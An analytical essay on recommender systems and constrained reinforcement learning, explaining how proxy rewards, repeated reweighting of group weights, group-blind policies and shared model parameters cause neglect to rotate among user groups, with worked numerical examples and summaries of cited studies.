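B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on task 1 and task 2 is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is the increase in the personal cost of extra effort on task 2 when the worker does slightly more of task 1, and C₂₂ is the increase when the worker does slightly more of task 2. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort that each extra unit on task 1 draws away from task 2. If an extra hour on task 1 is worth 10 but takes half an hour from task 2, where an hour is worth 16, the employer loses 8 on task 2 and should pay 2 for the extra hour instead of 10. The rate is even lower if the measurement is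 noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a home-building contractor who can move effort freely between tasks, one of which is vital but impossible to measure. The best linear contract is then a fixed wage with no bonus, because any bonus for a measured task would draw all the effort to it and make the job worthless. This result relies on people doing some work without a bonus. Reinforcement learning has no counterpart to that, because a system can't learn from a constant reward.

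Their advice on dividing work is easier to transfer. They find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Designers of a recommender with several slots could similarly let the learned policy fill most of them and use a simple rule to reserve one for group D. The policy could not take that slot, however strongly it optimised for the other groups.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff instead of outside representatives where it was hard to measure each person's sales. Their model predicts this, since outside representatives usually depend more on commission, but other explanations could fit the pattern.

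### Changing the reward as results come in

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that designers should keep revising the reward. In an extended version of their model, the designer inspects the state of the world at regular intervals and can replace the proxy or switch the system off. Inspections alone don't make the system safe, because before the next one it might destroy much of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning it reduces omitted attributes only when this benefits included ones.

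The designer then builds the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a small increase in an attribute divided by the cost of that increase. Near the starting point, any rise in this proxy also raises true utility. The designer has to inspect the results and choose the attributes again before the state has moved too far.

In the four-group recommender, let utility be the sum of the square roots of all four returns. The neediest group then has the highest sensitivity, so the advice is to patch for that group, as designers in the patching loop already do. Whether the patch helps depends on its size. Suppose groups A, B, C and D have shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.08, the reward counts only D, and D's gains come entirely from C at first. Moving 0.07 from C to D gives each of them 0.15 and raises utility from 1.932 to 1.955, although both are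 now below a floor of 0.2. Moving 0.14 swaps the shares of C and D, which returns utility to 1.932. If nobody intervenes, D eventually gets every request and utility falls to 1.

A stricter version of the remedy avoids this by having the proxy count only the most and least sensitive attributes while the system holds all the others constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this leads to the best achievable state if the compactness condition holds and no extra unit of an attribute adds more value or takes fewer resources than the one before. In the example, the system first trades between A and D until each has 0.24, at which point every group meets its floor of 0.2. It then trades between B and C until each has 0.26, and two more rounds give every group 0.25.

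Neth objects that the stricter version requires designers to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and that designers who could do this would hardly need a proxy. This objection is weaker for groups, because an annual survey might measure D's return well enough to guide a patch but provide far too little data to train on. Holding the other groups constant is harder. It is simple with four items and one slot, but in a large recommender almost any change for one group affects others.

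Neth suggests the less demanding procedure of optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse and then looking for a better one. Designers need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be difficult. A group's return might fall because a competitor has launched a better service, in which case stopping the optimisation would not help. Harm can also take time to appear. If D's members gradually lose patience and leave after several months, the designers may have made further patches by then and be unable to tell which one was responsible.

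## How repeated reweighting makes the worst-off group rotate

Linear weighting alone can keep neglect moving between groups, even when the reward counts every group and some policy would meet every floor. In the group-blind recommender with four groups and one slot, showing A's item instead of B's on a request always changes the reward by the difference between the two groups' weights, however many requests A already has. The best policy therefore gives every request to the group with the largest weight, even if its lead is slight. With weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, A gets every request until the designers raise B's weight to 0.27, and then B gets them all.

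Small changes in the weights have such large effects because the frontier is flat. If it curved outwards, each further gain for A would take more from the other groups, and a small change in the weights would move the shares only a little. Achievable sets in Markov decision processes generally have flat faces like this one. A linear reward always has a best policy at a corner, and the best corner changes abruptly when the weights change enough. A large recommender probably has many corners close together, so its jumps would be smaller than the ones here.

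### A four-round cycle

Suppose every group has a floor of 0.2 and the designers revise each group's weight after every round with this rule:

new weight = the larger of 0 and (old weight + 0.2 − return)

At each revision, the designers raise the weight of any group below its floor and lower the weight of any group above it. They start with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and after each revision they retrain until they have the best policy for the new weights.

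| Round | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Weight on D | Group that gets the slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | A |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | B |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | C |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | D |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | A |

In the first round A has a return of 1, so its weight would become 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, and the rule sets it to 0. The other three groups have a return of 0, so each gains 0.2. B now has the largest weight, so it gets the slot. From round 5 the weights repeat every four rounds, so the cycle never ends.

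In each round, three of the four groups get nothing, yet each group averages 0.25 over four rounds, which is above its floor. How much that average helps a group depends on how long a round lasts. If the designers retrain once a month, D's members see nothing they want for three months at a time, and some of them will probably leave. Hardly anyone would notice the gaps if the slot rotated from one request to the next.

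Smaller revisions don't help, because the policy depends only on which weight is largest. Suppose the designers make every change a tenth as large and give the slot to the earlier letter when weights tie. A, B and C then share the first nine rounds, and D gets its first turn in the tenth round instead of the fourth. From the seventh round, the slot goes to A, B, C and D in order, as before.

### A game that settles only on average

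The good averages follow from the update rule. In every round a group's weight rises by at least its shortfall, so its total shortfall over many rounds can't exceed its final weight. No weight in the table is above 0.7, so after 100 rounds no group's average return can be more than 0.007 below its floor. This doesn't limit how badly a group can do in any single round.

We can also see this as a game between a learner, who picks the policy, and an opponent, who picks the weights. The learner tries to maximize the weighted sum of returns and the opponent tries to minimize it, so the opponent puts weight on groups that are doing badly. If the weights must sum to 1, the game has one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. At this equilibrium, the four groups have equal shares and equal weights, and the weighted sum is 0.25.

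Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, proved that repeated play approaches such an equilibrium on average. Applied to this game, their method has the opponent multiply each group's weight after every round by a number below 1 raised to the power of the group's return, so that well-served groups lose weight fastest. The learner responds each time with the best policy for the current weights. After T rounds with n groups, the average of the learner's policies gives every group at least the equilibrium value minus

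√(2 ln n / T) + (ln n) / T

With four groups, this guarantee reaches the floor of 0.2 after about 1,200 rounds. It is a worst-case bound, and the rule in the table needed only four rounds. The proof also works if the learner gives the whole slot to one group in every round, so the guarantee does not prevent rotation.

The latest policy need not settle even if both sides adjust gradually. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) study a broad family of learning rules in which each player favours the options that have paid best so far, while a penalty discourages committing to a single option. They treat time as continuous, which amounts to taking infinitely small steps. If the two players' interests are exactly opposed and some equilibrium uses every option, play from almost any starting point returns arbitrarily close to where it began,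 infinitely often, whichever penalty each player uses. They prove this by showing that a set of starting points keeps its volume as play proceeds, so it can't shrink to a point, and that a quantity resembling the distance from equilibrium stays constant.

The four-group game has an equilibrium of the kind the theorem requires when the weights sum to 1. The theorem doesn't explain the cycle in the table, because that rule's weights can sum to anything and its learner jumps straight to the best policy. But it does show that taking sufficiently small steps won't always stop a cycle.

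Steps of ordinary size can make the rotation worse. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one player chooses x to make the product xy small and another chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both players repeatedly move at the same time by a tenth of their gradient, in the direction that most quickly improves their own result, their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step, or 64% over 100 steps. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. With steps a tenth as long and ten times as many of them, the distance still grows by 5%.

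### Oscillation in constrained reinforcement learning

Researchers have measured this kind of cycling in constrained reinforcement learning, where a system maximises its reward while keeping other long-run quantities within limits. The standard method gives each limit a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and updates it with the rule from the four-group example, multiplied by a step size. Most of these experiments use simulated robots with a single limit, and none involves groups of users, so they show how the rule behaves but not how often neglect rotates among people.

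In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020), robots had to reach goals without touching hazards too often. In most of the environments, the number of contacts either oscillated or overshot the limit and was slow to settle. Stooke and colleagues attribute this to the multiplier that sets the penalty, which adds up past violations. It keeps rising until the robot is back within the limit, so the penalty is largest just as it stops being needed. The robot becomes overcautious, the multiplier shrinks and the violations return. A neglected group's weight would likewise peak just as the group reached its floor, and the excess weight would disadvantage other groups.

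Updating the multiplier in larger steps made the swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared. But with the largest steps, the penalty jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. The paper's remedy borrows from PID control, a standard engineering technique. The multiplier responds to the current violation and to any rise in violations, as well as to the accumulated total. Adding the term for the current violation removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards fairly high for step sizes from about 0.0001 to 0.1.

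This works partly because the robot's policy changes only a little between updates. If designers retrain a recommender to its optimum at every update, a better rule for setting the weights can't stop one group from getting the whole slot. With a linear reward and a flat frontier, the optimum gives the whole slot to one group whenever that group has the largest weight.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. With the standard method, a typical run ended with the walker either lying on the ground, within the limit, or walking upright, above it. The average of several runs looked stable, although the individual runs swung widely. Designers who look at a group's average over several retrainings could similarly miss changes in which group is worst off.

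Their own method, ReLOAD, uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which bends the path towards the equilibrium. Both the policy and the multiplier have to be updated this way, because some games keep cycling if only one is. The walker trained with ReLOAD learned to move on its knees, which satisfied both aims. Across five control tasks with eight runs each, ReLOAD ended with a higher average score than the alternatives, including PID control. The researchers chose those tasks because standard methods oscillate on them, so the results don't show how common oscillation is. They also found that an earlier benchmark had avoided oscillation by using extreme limits. Their proof of convergence doesn't cover neural network policies.

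Oscillation is still a problem in 2026. *LOCU* (2026) tests PID control on a task with several constraints, which is closer to having four groups compete for a slot. Only a narrow range of settings kept the system fairly steadily near its limits, and the paper suggests that the robustness seen with one constraint can weaken when several act on the same policy. *CSPO* (2026) also criticizes PID control, for adding settings to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more complex controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It reports less oscillation than earlier methods, but only in simulation.

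The opponent's choice of multiplier can jump too. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the policy stays fixed and the objective is linear in the multiplier, the best multiplier is either zero or the largest value allowed. The paper's alternative permits values in between, and it kept average costs within the limit in all six test settings.

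The nearest commercial case comes from the online retailer JD.com. In *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pick out and explain technical terms in product descriptions, with separate rewards for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and user interest. Under two standard training methods, the scores fluctuated and some collapsed late in training. Mao and colleagues blame a "reward tug-of-war", in which heavily weighted objectives overwhelm weaker ones. Neither method revises the weights during training, so reweighting can't be the only cause of these swings. The comparison is also limited because the competing objectives were qualities of the text rather than the interests of different users.

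### Dents in the frontier

A frontier can also have concave stretches, where it curves inwards. Suppose there are two groups and three policies, with returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). No policy dominates another, so all three are on the frontier. With weight w on the first group and 1 − w on the second, the policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so linear weighting never selects (4, 4). If both floors were 3, designers could try every weight, see neglect switch from one group to the other, and wrongly conclude that the floors conflict.

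Randomising between policies fills in the dent in the frontier. A policy that tosses a fair coin and then follows one of the two lopsided policies has average returns of (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) for both groups. Biased coins produce every other point on the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Once these policies are available, (4, 4) is no longer on the frontier.

But the frontier is now flat, so linear weighting still can't pick out its middle. With equal weights, every point on the line scores 5, and training may end at any of them. Designers therefore can't stop the rotation by searching for perfect weights. In the four-group example, a policy of equal shares is above every floor, so the rule lowers all the weights to 0. Every policy then scores the same, including one that always shows A's item.

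Moskovitz and colleagues use "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can find the right multipliers, fix them and train on the resulting reward. An ordinary reinforcement-learning problem always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but a problem with constraints may need a randomised policy. On their five control tasks, agents trained with estimates of the best multipliers scored lower than agents trained with ReLOAD.

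### Policies that randomise or use the past

Designers can attach weights to the rank of each return rather than to particular groups. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses a welfare function called the generalised Gini function, which sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, returns of (10, 0) score 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2, while (5, 5) scores 5. If another objective falls behind, the larger weight shifts to it without anyone having to patch the reward.

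With such a function, it helps to know what each objective has already received. Suppose the first has received 10 and the second nothing, and the system can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). Adding (0, 10) is better because it brings the totals to (10, 10), which scores 10, while adding (5, 5) brings them to (15, 5), which scores 7, even though (5, 5) looks fairer on its own. Taking turns in this way is also rotation, but it happens within a single policy and quickly enough to even out the totals.

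Siddique and colleagues built three versions of a learning method. One maximises the welfare function, the next also tracks the rewards received so far, and the third adds randomised choices. They tested them in three simulated domains, with five runs of each method:

- In species conservation, the system manages endangered sea otters and the northern abalone they eat, and tries to keep the two populations in balance.
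- In resource gathering, it collects gold, gems and stones on a five-by-five grid, where a stone is worth 0.4 and the others are worth 1.
- In web advertising, it chooses between advertisements for seven products and one general advertisement.

The new methods had higher welfare scores than three existing ones in every domain. In species conservation, tracking past rewards improved the results and randomising improved them further. In resource gathering, the randomised version had the highest welfare but gathered resources less evenly than the other two, because it collected more overall. The species experiment also tested preferences absent from training, and on these the new methods kept the two populations closer together than the existing method they were built on did.

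The welfare comparison favours the new methods because they train on that score and the existing ones don't. Hypervolume, which reflects how wide a range of good trade-offs a method finds, is a more neutral measure. In resource gathering, the randomised version reached 24.4, against 17.5 for the best existing method. In the other two domains, its lead was much smaller than the variation between runs (2.91 against 2.82, and 10.62 against 10.55).

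The paper's theoretical results are weaker than their wording suggests. The paper claims that some history-dependent policy achieves higher welfare than any policy that ignores history, but the proof shows only that it does at least as well, which is obvious because a history-dependent policy can ignore the past. The result for randomised policies has the same gap, although the examples show that both kinds of policy can be strictly better. The paper also claims that the policies linear weighting can find always include one that is best for the welfare function. This is false without randomisation. If the available policies have returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the third has the highest welfare, but linear weighting never finds it.

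Siddique and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss concave parts of the frontier and handle only a limited set of discrete actions. They leave fairness between groups to future work. The objectives in their experiments are species, resources and products, and nobody revises the reward between rounds. The study therefore offers a possible way out of the patching loop but does not test it in that setting.

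### Smaller updates, concave objectives and mixtures

Smaller updates are the easiest remedy to try but the least reliable. Smaller changes to the weights made D wait longer in the four-group example, and in Stooke and colleagues' experiments they made the swings longer and larger. Smaller changes to the policy prevent the slot from passing to a new group all at once, but they don't remove the cause, because giving everything to one group still earns the most reward.

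A concave objective does remove the problem. (Here "concave" means that extra return counts for less the more a group already has, which is unrelated to dents in the frontier.) If the reward is the weighted sum of the square roots of the four returns, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the weights. With a weight of 1.1 on A and 1 on each of the others, A gets 0.287 and the others get about 0.238 each. Under linear weighting, the same weights would give A everything. A's weight could be as much as 41% above the others before any group fell below 0.2, so the designers would have a wide margin for error. However, this objective depends on long-run totals, whereas an ordinary reward adds up step by step, so the designers need a learning method that can handle such totals.

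Rewarding randomness has a similar effect. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and proves that the final policy then comes close to the best one that satisfies the constraints. In the four-group example, with a bonus of strength 1, the original starting weights give shares of 0.29, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21. Every group is above its floor in the first round, and the shares then move towards 0.25.

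The bonus also rewards showing items that nobody wants. If the catalogue included two items that no group valued, the same process would settle with each group at exactly 0.2 and a fifth of all requests going to those two items. A service with another goal, such as total viewing time, would have a reason to avoid showing them. The guarantee can also take many updates to reach. For the fastest of Lu and colleagues' simple single-loop methods, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the number of updates by about 11.

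The remaining option is to keep the policies from past rounds and choose among them at random. In the example, an equal mix of the four one-item policies gives every group 0.25 immediately. Such a mix also proves that some policy can meet all the floors. Lu and colleagues object that it requires storing every past policy and that the guarantee holds only on average over the random choice, so the policy in use may violate the constraints badly. Averaging the policies into a single neural network would save storage, but when Moskovitz and colleagues averaged the networks' parameters on a simple two-state problem, the result did not converge.

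The seriousness of the second objection depends on how often the system chooses a policy at random. If it chooses once and uses that policy for everyone, three groups get nothing. If it chooses once for each user, every group averages 0.25, but only a quarter of its members ever see their item. If it chooses again for each request, every member sees their item about a quarter of the time. Choosing for each request is safe in the example because one request doesn't affect the next. Where today's recommendation changes what a user wants tomorrow, the average guarantee applies only if the system keeps using the policy it picks. Switching partway could produce returns that differ from the mix's average.

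## How one policy shared by all groups creates avoidable conflict

The Pareto frontier depends on the policy class as well as on what users want. In the four-group example, a group-blind policy cannot meet floors of 0.3, but a policy that sees each user's group easily can. Two services could therefore have the same history, in which D falls behind, then C, then B, even though only one has to choose who loses and the other could end the conflict by letting its policy use more information. A proof that the floors cannot be met applies only to a particular policy class and may fail for a larger one.

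Extra information can't shrink the achievable set, because a policy can always ignore it. Even poor information can help a lot. Suppose the system can't see a user's group, but the user's first click points to the right group 30% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to point to any of the other three. If the system always shows the item for the group that the click points to, each group's return is 0.3 and every group reaches its floor. A useless hint would be right 25% of the time, so five percentage points of accuracy are enough to make an impossible set of floors achievable.

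### The cost of not knowing who is asking

Ling and Ziani calculate the loss from a group-blind policy. In their model, users arrive one at a time, and the platform shows each of them a fixed number of items and learns only the scores of those items. Regret is the total shortfall from the best possible recommendations across all users. The average shortfall per user shrinks towards zero as the system learns if regret grows more slowly than the number of users, but it never goes away if regret grows linearly.

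A group-blind policy chooses items without knowing which group the user belongs to. Any such policy provably has linear regret whenever the best selection for the whole population is not the best one for some group. The expected value of its choices is an average over the whole population, so it can do no better than the population's best selection. A policy that switched to a better selection for members of the badly served group would outperform that selection by a fixed average amount per user, equal to the group's share of users times the improvement for its members. The group-blind policy loses at least that much per user on average, however much data it collects.

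In the simplest version of one example, two groups make up 2/3 and 1/3 of users. There is one slot, and each group values its own item at 1 and the other group's at 0. The group-blind policy with the highest total value always shows the majority's item and averages 2/3 per user, while a policy that uses group membership to choose the item averages 1. After 3,000 users the shortfall is 1,000, and the minority bears all of it.

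If the designers set a floor of 0.5 for the minority, a group-blind policy has to show the minority's item half the time. The majority's return falls from 1 to 0.5, and the average over all users falls from 0.67 to 0.5. This apparently severe conflict between the groups arises entirely because the policy cannot tell which group a user belongs to.

Few commercial recommenders have this little information about the user, because most use the current user's viewing history. The result applies more directly to the parts of a service that treat everyone alike, such as a front page for visitors who haven't logged in.

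### Too little data or the wrong data

Seeing membership creates a learning problem when groups overlap. With eight groups, there can be up to 256 combinations of memberships, which Ling and Ziani call intersections, and many of them will have few users. They compare three ways of learning, all of which adapt a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound). UCB gives each item its average score so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, then shows the items with the highest totals. The bonus is the largest possible score times

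√(2 ln t / N)

where t counts the users so far and N is the number of times the system has tried the item. Rarely tried items get a large bonus, so the system keeps testing them.

- Intersection-fitting runs a separate copy of UCB for each intersection and shares nothing between them.
- Inner-Outer UCB keeps one table of scores per group. Each of the user's groups proposes a full selection, and the user gets the one with the highest average total.
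- Group-Item UCB also keeps one table per group, but it can combine items favoured by different groups in one selection.

Only intersection-fitting is guaranteed to bring its average shortfall to zero for every intersection and every group. This guarantee can remain uninformative for a long time. For an intersection with 1% of users and a catalogue of 15 items, its limit on regret after 200,000 users is still higher than the most that the intersection's 2,000 visitors could lose. Some of this slowness is unavoidable. Ling and Ziani prove that, for any algorithm, there are cases in which a group's regret is at least proportional to the square root of its number of visits. In this worst case, a group with a hundredth as many visits has a minimum loss per visit ten times as large.

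The other two methods pool data across intersections, which is faster but can mislead the system. Ling and Ziani construct a case with groups A and B and items x and y. People who belong only to A are 80% of users and value x at 1 and y at 0. People who belong to both groups are 10% and value x at 0 and y at 0.5. People who belong only to B are the other 10% and value x at 0 and y at 0.6. Most of A's data comes from people who value x, so x always scores highly in A's table, and the system keeps showing x to people in both groups, who get nothing from it. Group B's average return settles at no more than 0.3, although always showing y to its members would give them an average of 0.55. With a floor of 0.5, the system would neglect B even though it sees everyone's membership and has unlimited data.

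The experiments tested both dangers. The Goodreads simulation uses the real memberships of eight book clubs, but the researchers made up the ratings by averaging the tastes of each reader's clubs. The BoardGameGeek simulation uses real average ratings for each intersection of nine themes, such as people who play games from two particular themes. The table gives the average regret per intersection, in rating points, after 200,000 users for Goodreads and 10 million for BoardGameGeek.

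| Simulation | Group-blind | Intersection-fitting | Inner-Outer | Group-Item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodreads, 15 books, 1 slot | 728 | 514 | 44 | 44 |
| Goodreads, 15 books, 5 slots | 2,250 | 615 | 1,097 | 13 |
| BoardGameGeek, 15 games, 1 slot | 89,014 | 36,948 | 61,128 | 61,128 |
| BoardGameGeek, 15 games, 5 slots | 212,756 | 33,921 | 79,981 | 74,248 |
| BoardGameGeek, 72 games, 1 slot | 306,411 | 236,752 | 317,283 | 317,283 |

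Pooling worked very well for the book clubs, where the tastes of an intersection were an average of its groups' tastes. It worked worse than separate learning for the board games, and in the last row it was slightly worse than ignoring groups. Inner-Outer UCB also did poorly with five slots in the second row, plausibly because it has to take one club's whole selection.

These results don't show which situation is more common, because the invented ratings for Goodreads favour pooling and the researchers removed universally popular games from the BoardGameGeek catalogue to make personalisation matter more. The results do show that giving a policy access to group membership is not enough to remove a conflict, because the system also has to learn from the right people's data.

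### One scoring formula for everyone

A recommender can have detailed data on each user and still force groups to compete if one part of it is the same for everyone. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) describes a design common at large platforms. A first stage cuts millions of items to hundreds or thousands, several models predict how the user would respond to each one, and a final formula adds the predictions using fixed weights. The paper's running example is a hypothetical job site where one group prefers attractive-sounding jobs worth clicking on and another prefers jobs that fit their background and are worth applying for. The paper doesn't measure whether real groups differ in this way.

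Invented numbers show how the shared weights create a conflict. Suppose job P has an 80% chance of a click and a 10% chance of an application, while job Q has chances of 50% and 40%. The first group's satisfaction is 0.8 times the chance of a click plus 0.2 times the chance of an application, and the second group's weights are reversed. P is worth 0.66 to the first group and 0.24 to the second, while Q is worth 0.48 to the first and 0.42 to the second.

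If the site gives clicks more than half of the weight, everyone sees P, and if less than half, everyone sees Q. With floors of 0.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second, one group is always neglected, and no random mixture of the two jobs meets both floors. Designers who adjusted the weights after each complaint would switch between P and Q indefinitely. With separate weights for each group, the first would see P, the second would see Q, and both would be above their floors.

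Better predictions wouldn't help here, since the example already assumes perfect ones. Hsu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the difference in satisfaction between two groups of users who look identical to the platform. Part of the limit depends on the models' errors, and the rest depends on how far the shared weights are from each group's preferences. Making every model accurate removes only the first part, so accurate models don't rule out a gap, though the limit doesn't prove that any particular system has one. They also show that the first stage can cause a gap by discarding the jobs that one group wants, which no later choice of weights can bring back.

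Their remedy keeps a single set of weights and searches for a better compromise, one that does well on both average satisfaction and equality between groups. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of earlier trials to decide which weights to try next. On three public datasets and one synthetic one, with simulated differences in preferences, it produced more equal results than random search or a search for satisfaction alone. On one dataset, average satisfaction was slightly lower than with random search. This moves the system closer to the frontier for shared weights, but it can't do what separate weights do in the example.

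### One set of parameters for every objective

The conflict can also arise inside the model that makes the predictions. When one neural network learns several tasks, the tasks share some of its parameters, and a change that improves one prediction can make another worse. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Layered Extraction (PLE)*, call this the seesaw phenomenon. They studied a video recommender at the Chinese company Tencent, using about a billion records from eight days of use. The system predicted whether someone would watch a video past a minimum time and how much of it they would complete.

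The researchers trained a separate network for each of two tasks and compared the pair with networks that learned both. They measured the first task by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random video that someone watched above one they didn't, and the second by average squared error. The separate networks had an AUC of 0.6787 and an error of 0.1321. A network that shared some layers in only one direction improved the AUC to 0.6823 but worsened the error to 0.1346. Six of the seven shared designs that the researchers used for comparison did worse than the separate networks on one of the two tasks.

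The separate networks matched each shared network on the task where that shared network did badly, so this is not a limit of the data. Tang, Liu and colleagues' design, PLE, did better still, with 0.6831 and 0.1307. It divides the network into parts called experts. Some experts are trained on every task and others on only one, and another component sets how much weight each expert gets for a given input. In a four-week live test, PLE increased views per user by 4.17% and watch time by 3.57% compared with separate networks, while the simplest shared design reduced them by 1.65% and 1.79%.

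An older design called MMOE shares all its experts between tasks. In principle, it could learn to give zero weight to the experts a task doesn't need, which would make it behave like a simpler version of PLE. In the experiments, it never gave any expert zero weight. Enlarging the policy class is therefore not always enough, because training may not find the good policies in it. The seesaw also depends on the tasks. When Tang, Liu and colleagues paired completion with clicks, two tasks with a simpler relationship, nearly every shared design did at least as well as separate networks on both.

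Later work suggests that newer networks have the same problem. *OneRank* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that recommenders built on Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, remain prone to the seesaw if every task uses the same internal summary of the user. Its design gives each task its own channel and stops one task's training signal from altering another's. *JevRec* (2026) measures the conflict directly in a recommender based on a language model, which must learn both the length and the content of its output. It compares the directions in which the two objectives would change the shared parameters, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The average was −0.105 when both objectives used the same output layer and −0.015 when each had its own. The first figure indicates a mild conflict, but it was negative at every recorded point, so more training did not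 resolve it.

*SMES* (2026) describes a redesign at Kuaishou that raised watch time by 0.31%, likes by 0.64%, follows by 1.56% and comments by 2.45% in a one-week live test on 3.5% of traffic. The previous system could therefore be improved on all four objectives at once, although the test can't show how much of the gain came from reducing conflict between them.

None of these studies of predictions and objectives compares groups of users. The mechanism probably applies to groups too, because a group with unusual tastes also pulls shared parameters in its own direction, and a small group supplies little of the training data. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) names two conditions in which sharing does harm: poorly aligned objectives and a shared part of the network that is too small. A survey, *Joint Modeling in Recommendations* (2025), distinguishes the seesaw from trade-offs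 between objectives. The distinction matters when patching a reward, because changing the network may fix a seesaw but can't remove a trade-off in what people want.

### Creators competing for exposure

More information can remove a conflict between viewers because a good recommendation for one viewer doesn't use up another's. Likewise, accurate predictions for group A don't use up the accuracy available for group D. But creators share a fixed amount of exposure. If a service makes one recommendation to each of 500 users, creators receive 500 recommendations in total under any policy. With 200 creators, the average is 2.5, so no policy could give every creator at least 3, however much the service knew about its users.

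The single slot in the four-group example is scarce for users only because the policy is group-blind. It is always scarce for creators, so a patch that gives neglected creators more exposure takes exposure from other creators. Users may also lose if they get items they like less.

In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) study when this happens. In their model, each user gets one recommendation, which benefits the user and the item equally. They measure a user's result as a share of what the user's favourite item would give, and an item's result as a share of what it would get if shown to everyone. The system then maximises the worst-off user's result, provided the worst-off item gets at least a chosen fraction of the best result the worst-off item could have.

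Users lose little from fairness to items when their tastes differ. Suppose there are two items, and half of the users strongly prefer each one. Showing everyone their favourite is best for the users and also treats the items equally. If all users strongly prefer the same item, giving the other item half of the recommendations makes every user lose about half of their satisfaction. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, for two types of user with opposite preferences over any number of items, the worst-off user loses least when the types are equally common and loses more as one type becomes dominant. They conclude that designers should set fairness requirements for a whole service, not separately for groups of users with similar tastes.

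The second theorem concerns users whose preferences the system estimates badly. A service that knows nothing about a new user might assume that they have average tastes. No item then looks especially good for them, so giving them the items nobody else wants appears to do them little harm. Without any requirement for items, at least one best policy limits the worst-off user's loss from this ignorance to half of their satisfaction, but under the strictest requirement they can lose almost all of it. A patch for creators could therefore move neglect to the users the service knows least about.

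This did not happen on average in a prototype the researchers built to recommend computer science preprints. They estimated each reader's interests from the text of papers the reader had written, then ran experiments with 200 papers and 500 readers at a time. Guaranteeing the worst-off paper up to about 90% of its best possible result harmed readers fairly little, but the harm rose steeply beyond that and was greater among readers with similar interests. The researchers also treated a tenth of the readers as unknown. These readers already did so badly without any requirement for papers that adding one made little difference to them.

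These results are mildly reassuring about requirements for items and discouraging about new users. They are averages over ten experiments, so they don't rule out large losses for particular readers. Satisfaction was also measured only by the similarity between texts. That similarity does predict which papers the readers went on to cite, but citations reflect only a small part of what someone wants to read.

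### Group labels and what people want

The simplest way to enlarge the policy class is to let the policy see group membership, but this raises serious objections. Hsu and colleagues cite concerns about disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their demographic group, and report that it is common to use a single set of weights for everyone for this reason. Group membership is also private. A service may not know its users' religion or ethnicity, and asking or guessing creates a sensitive record that could leak or be used for other purposes. Users may also reasonably dislike a service that chooses jobs for them based on their sex, even if the average member of their group would benefit.

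Group labels also predict individual preferences imperfectly. Ling and Ziani show that the best policy with access to each person's relevant characteristics does at least as well as the best policy with access only to their groups, which does at least as well as the best group-blind policy. If a fifth of each group's members prefer some other group's item, a policy based on labels gives every group a return of 0.8, while a policy based on each person's preferences gives every group a return of 1 and needs no labels.

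On the job site, the designers could therefore set each person's weights from their own record of clicks and applications. A member of the first group who cares mainly about applying would then see suitable jobs, which would not happen if the weights were based on group membership. New users have no such record, but the service could ask them what they are looking for. Even a rough answer may be enough to make the floors compatible, as the hint from a first click shows.

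Some of the objections still apply to preference data. A detailed history can reveal someone's religion or health as clearly as a label would, and a model can use it in place of the label. A service also collects data fastest from the people who use it most, so it will have the least data about a group it has driven away. Designers still need some membership data to calculate group returns, although they could collect it from a sample of volunteers and keep it out of the policy's inputs.

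## How to test whether every group's floor can be met

A missing reward term, rotating weights or a shared policy can keep neglect moving between groups even when some policy would meet every group's floor. Designers can test whether such a policy exists, but first they need to check that the groups their patches are meant to help have fallen behind.

### Lowest-ranked groups and measurement noise

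If "neglected" means ranked last, some group is always neglected, however well the system serves everyone, and raising that group's return only puts another group last. Floors avoid this problem because every group can be above its floor at once.

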